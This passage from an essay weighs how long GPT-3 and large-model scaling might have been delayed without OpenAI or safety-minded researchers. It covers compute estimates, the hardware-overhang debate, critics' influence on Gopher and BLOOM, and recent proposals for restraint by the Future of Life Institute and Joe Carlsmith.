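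Hao's reporting suggests that GPT-3 didn't convince the people in charge at other companies. Google's leaders ignored Jeff Dean's proposal for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook researchers asked for more resources, were turned down, and used what computing power they could find. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added language models to their research without giving up other projects. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there could have raised $1 billion for an expensive technology without saying exactly what it would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody besides OpenAI put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

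This is good evidence about the investment boom that followed ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in computing, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. A company could afford to train a model like that without betting billions on language models, and several did. By the end of 2021, Chinese developers had announced Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, both larger than GPT-3.

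### Evidence for a short delay

Other companies were also making language models bigger. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher, lists many of the models below.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | Dense |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Dense |
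| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Dense |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Dense |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 619 billion | Sparse |
| Switch-C | Google | January 2021 | 1.57 trillion | Sparse |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Dense |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Dense |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Dense |

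GShard and Switch-C are sparse models, so their parameter counts in this table don't show that Google passed OpenAI within a month. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only one or two of them. A model with a hundred experts of 10 billion parameters each has a trillion parameters, but if each token goes to only one expert, training it takes roughly as much computation as training a dense model with 10 billion.

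For a dense model, a standard estimate of the arithmetic is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six stands for two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on 300 billion tokens, so GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and Gopher about 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>. For a sparse model, *N* has to be the number of parameters that each token uses. That is why Rethink Priorities counts a model as similar to GPT-3 only if it is dense and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Switch-C doesn't qualify.

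Dense models are the fairer comparison. The size of the largest dense model outside OpenAI doubled in the five months between Megatron and Turing-NLG. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters around July 2021, about 14 months after GPT-3. This is a crude extrapolation, and there was no guarantee that anyone would fund the next doubling.

A bigger problem with using these models as evidence is that Nvidia was following OpenAI's design. Nvidia's paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019), describes its largest model, trained on 512 GPUs, as similar to GPT-2. Megatron therefore shows that others would soon have enlarged GPT-2 once they had seen it, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if GPT-2 had never appeared. Nvidia also published its code. A student who had helped to replicate GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same.

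### How long the delay might have been

Ben Cottier, who carried out the Rethink Priorities study, tried to work out when GPT-3 should have arrived, given what anyone could see in early 2020. He combined three rough answers:

- The average trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, or 25 months after the real date. He gave this a weight of 30%, since the largest models usually run ahead of the average.
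- Allowing for that, by looking for the point where the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's computation, gave July 2020, two months after the real date. This got 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large models at a safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. This got 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier's 90% range runs from 5 to 17 months, and he thought it should probably be wider. The result depends heavily on the weights, because the two trend-based methods differ by almost two years.

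Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published, another developer would have either discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 within about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

Gopher is poor evidence that restraint by safety researchers would have delayed scaling only briefly, even though DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Irving told Cottier that the people behind Gopher had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI, because they wanted to use them for alignment research. GPT-3 then increased the project's momentum within the company. Gopher is therefore better evidence that DeepMind would have scaled up language models without GPT-3 than that it would have done so without safety researchers.

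If Amodei's group alone had refused to work on scaling, a model like GPT-3 would probably have come about a year later. If every safety researcher had refused, and GPT-2 had come late or attracted less attention, a delay of two or three years seems possible.

A much longer delay seems unlikely, because training a model like GPT-3 was getting cheaper. Gwern's rule of thumb was that someone tries a large experiment when their resources, multiplied by their fanaticism, pass a certain level. As computing gets cheaper, less fanatical people can try it. He thought this was why a breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012, when the necessary hardware cost about $1,000, although many companies could have afforded it years earlier. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of the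 original's cost. If the cost had kept falling at that rate, the same run would have cost about $250,000 by 2024, which some people could spend without anyone's permission. Some of the savings came from tools that companies built because of GPT-3, so the cost would have fallen more slowly without it.

The laboratories did practise a milder restraint. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane, who studied these decisions, that delaying was one way the company could address the risks of AGI, but that a few months "doesn't really count". DeepMind's delay may have mattered a little, since it was nearly as long as Cottier's estimate of how early GPT-3 was.

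### Would a later GPT-3 have been more dangerous?

According to the hardware-overhang argument, a two-year delay would have let unused computing power build up and made the next jump larger. OPT-175B gives a rough idea of how much larger. The same training run became seven times cheaper in two years, so a laboratory with GPT-3's original budget could have bought about seven times as much computation in 2022. But Rae and colleagues note that GPT-3 itself took about ten times as much computation as earlier work. In trying to avoid a sudden jump, OpenAI therefore made a larger one than two years of waiting would have produced.

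The numbers look worse for a pause that begins now. On LessWrong, one critic of pausing calculated what three years would do:

1. Chips improve fourfold a year, which makes 64 times.
2. Better algorithms contribute another 64 times.
3. Companies' willingness to spend doubles each year, which adds 8 times.
4. Altogether, the first training run after the pause is about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

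The essay this critic was answering had already raised the same objection as Ellen, that demand for chips raises their supply, and had added that a pause would draw fewer people into the field. The result depends heavily on how much a pause would slow the three trends. If it halved their pace, so that each took three years to make a year and a half's progress, the jump would be about 180 times. The critic answered that video games and the everyday use of existing models would keep demand high, which is less convincing now than it would have been in 2019.

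AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for precedents and answers "No". This should lower confidence in the overhang argument a little, although few technologies have been held back while their main input kept getting cheaper.

Christiano thought that the overhang was real but that faster progress did more harm in other ways. He cares about the overhang because a system that is cheap to train is easier to scale up suddenly, and he would much rather see the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He also expects most useful safety research to happen shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems that misbehave. On that view, an extra year in 2019 was worth much less than an extra year just before that point.

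Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach entirely. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to solving alignment. If they are right about alignment, smoother progress would still lead to disaster, only more gradually.

### What the critical researchers changed

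The same question applies to Bender, Gebru and their colleagues. Did their critique delay, shrink or change any model?

DeepMind documented Gopher in formats that the critics had invented. Rae and colleagues include a model card, which Mitchell had proposed, and a datasheet, which Gebru and others had proposed in 2018 as a standard set of questions about a dataset. In the model card, they warn that Gopher works less well on some dialects, including African American English, and warn against building products on it without more analysis. They also admit that they didn't test for biases against people who belong to several groups at once.

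DeepMind's reasoning about filtering also resembled the critics'. It considered removing toxic text but decided against it, because such filters can introduce new biases against marginalised people. It credits this point to its own research, so the Stochastic Parrots paper may not have influenced the decision. A tenth of Gopher's training text still came from C4, a dataset filtered with a list of banned words that Bender and colleagues had criticised.

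But documenting Gopher's dataset didn't limit its size. It contains 2.35 billion documents and takes up 10.5 terabytes, about 18 times as much as GPT-3's. Bender and colleagues had wanted developers to collect no more data than they could afford to document properly. DeepMind filled in a form of a few pages, and answered "No" when asked whether there had been an ethical review of the data collection. "Stochastic Parrots" also couldn't have had much influence on the model itself, since DeepMind finished training Gopher three months before the paper appeared at FAccT.

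BLOOM, which an international project called BigScience released in 2022, is a better example of a model that the critics' ideas changed. Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who both co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, worked on it. Its training text covers 46 human languages, and the project documented its sources in unusual detail. French research agencies provided about €3 million of computing, so the project didn't depend on a large technology company. The critique changed how people built the model and for whom, but didn't make it smaller. It has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3.

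The critics may have affected the release of models more than their training. Gwern observed in 2022 that Google's two laboratories had turned strongly towards scaling but seemed unable to release products to the public. He had also expected fear of bad publicity to hold large companies back, and the critical researchers were a major source of it. It is a reasonable guess that they made Google more cautious, but other explanations, such as a wish to protect its search business, fit equally well.

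### Who asks for limits now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a shorter and stricter statement. In it, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it. The ban would apply to superintelligence rather than to models above a certain size, so a developer could keep scaling as long as it could claim that it wasn't building superintelligence.

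Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, published a long essay on restraint in 2026. It says that a cautious developer acting alone can "burn a lead", which means getting ahead and then spending the extra time on safety, or can drop out of the race and fall behind. Amodei's plan for GPT-3 was to burn a lead, and Ellen thinks he should have dropped out. Carlsmith sees the same weakness in both options, since a lead gives a developer only as much time as it is ahead, and dropping out leaves the other developers as dangerous as before. So the essay is mostly about restraint that many developers accept together, through national regulation or agreements between countries.

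Like Grace, Carlsmith argues that rivals don't always gain by racing, because a country that rushes ahead while the other holds back also raises its own risk of extinction. If a country races because it assumes its rival will, it can prompt the rival to race too.

Carlsmith also tries to say how much delay is worth having in an ideal world. Delay has a cost, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. If *r* is the risk of an AI catastrophe in a given year's version of the technology, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when

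$$r_t - r_{t+1} > b$$

where *b* is the yearly risk that safe superintelligence would remove. For someone who counts only people alive today, *b* is about 0.75 percentage points, the share of the world's population that dies each year. For someone concerned with the survival of civilisation, Carlsmith suggests about 0.1. So even a small yearly improvement in safety would justify waiting, probably for several years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, argued in 2026 for a few years at most.

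Christiano has guessed that accelerating AI by a year lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. The two estimates are compatible, and together they suggest that delaying GPT-3 by a year might have been worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about future generations, but hardly worthwhile for someone who doesn't.

Carlsmith supports restraint but worries about how it would work in practice. A worldwide limit could put AI under the control of very few people, a danger the critical researchers have warned about from the start. It could also help authoritarian governments catch up. Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated checks, each with a realistic way to pass, over a single pause that lasts until somebody proves AI safe. The conditions in the 2025 statement seem open to this objection, since broad scientific agreement could take decades.
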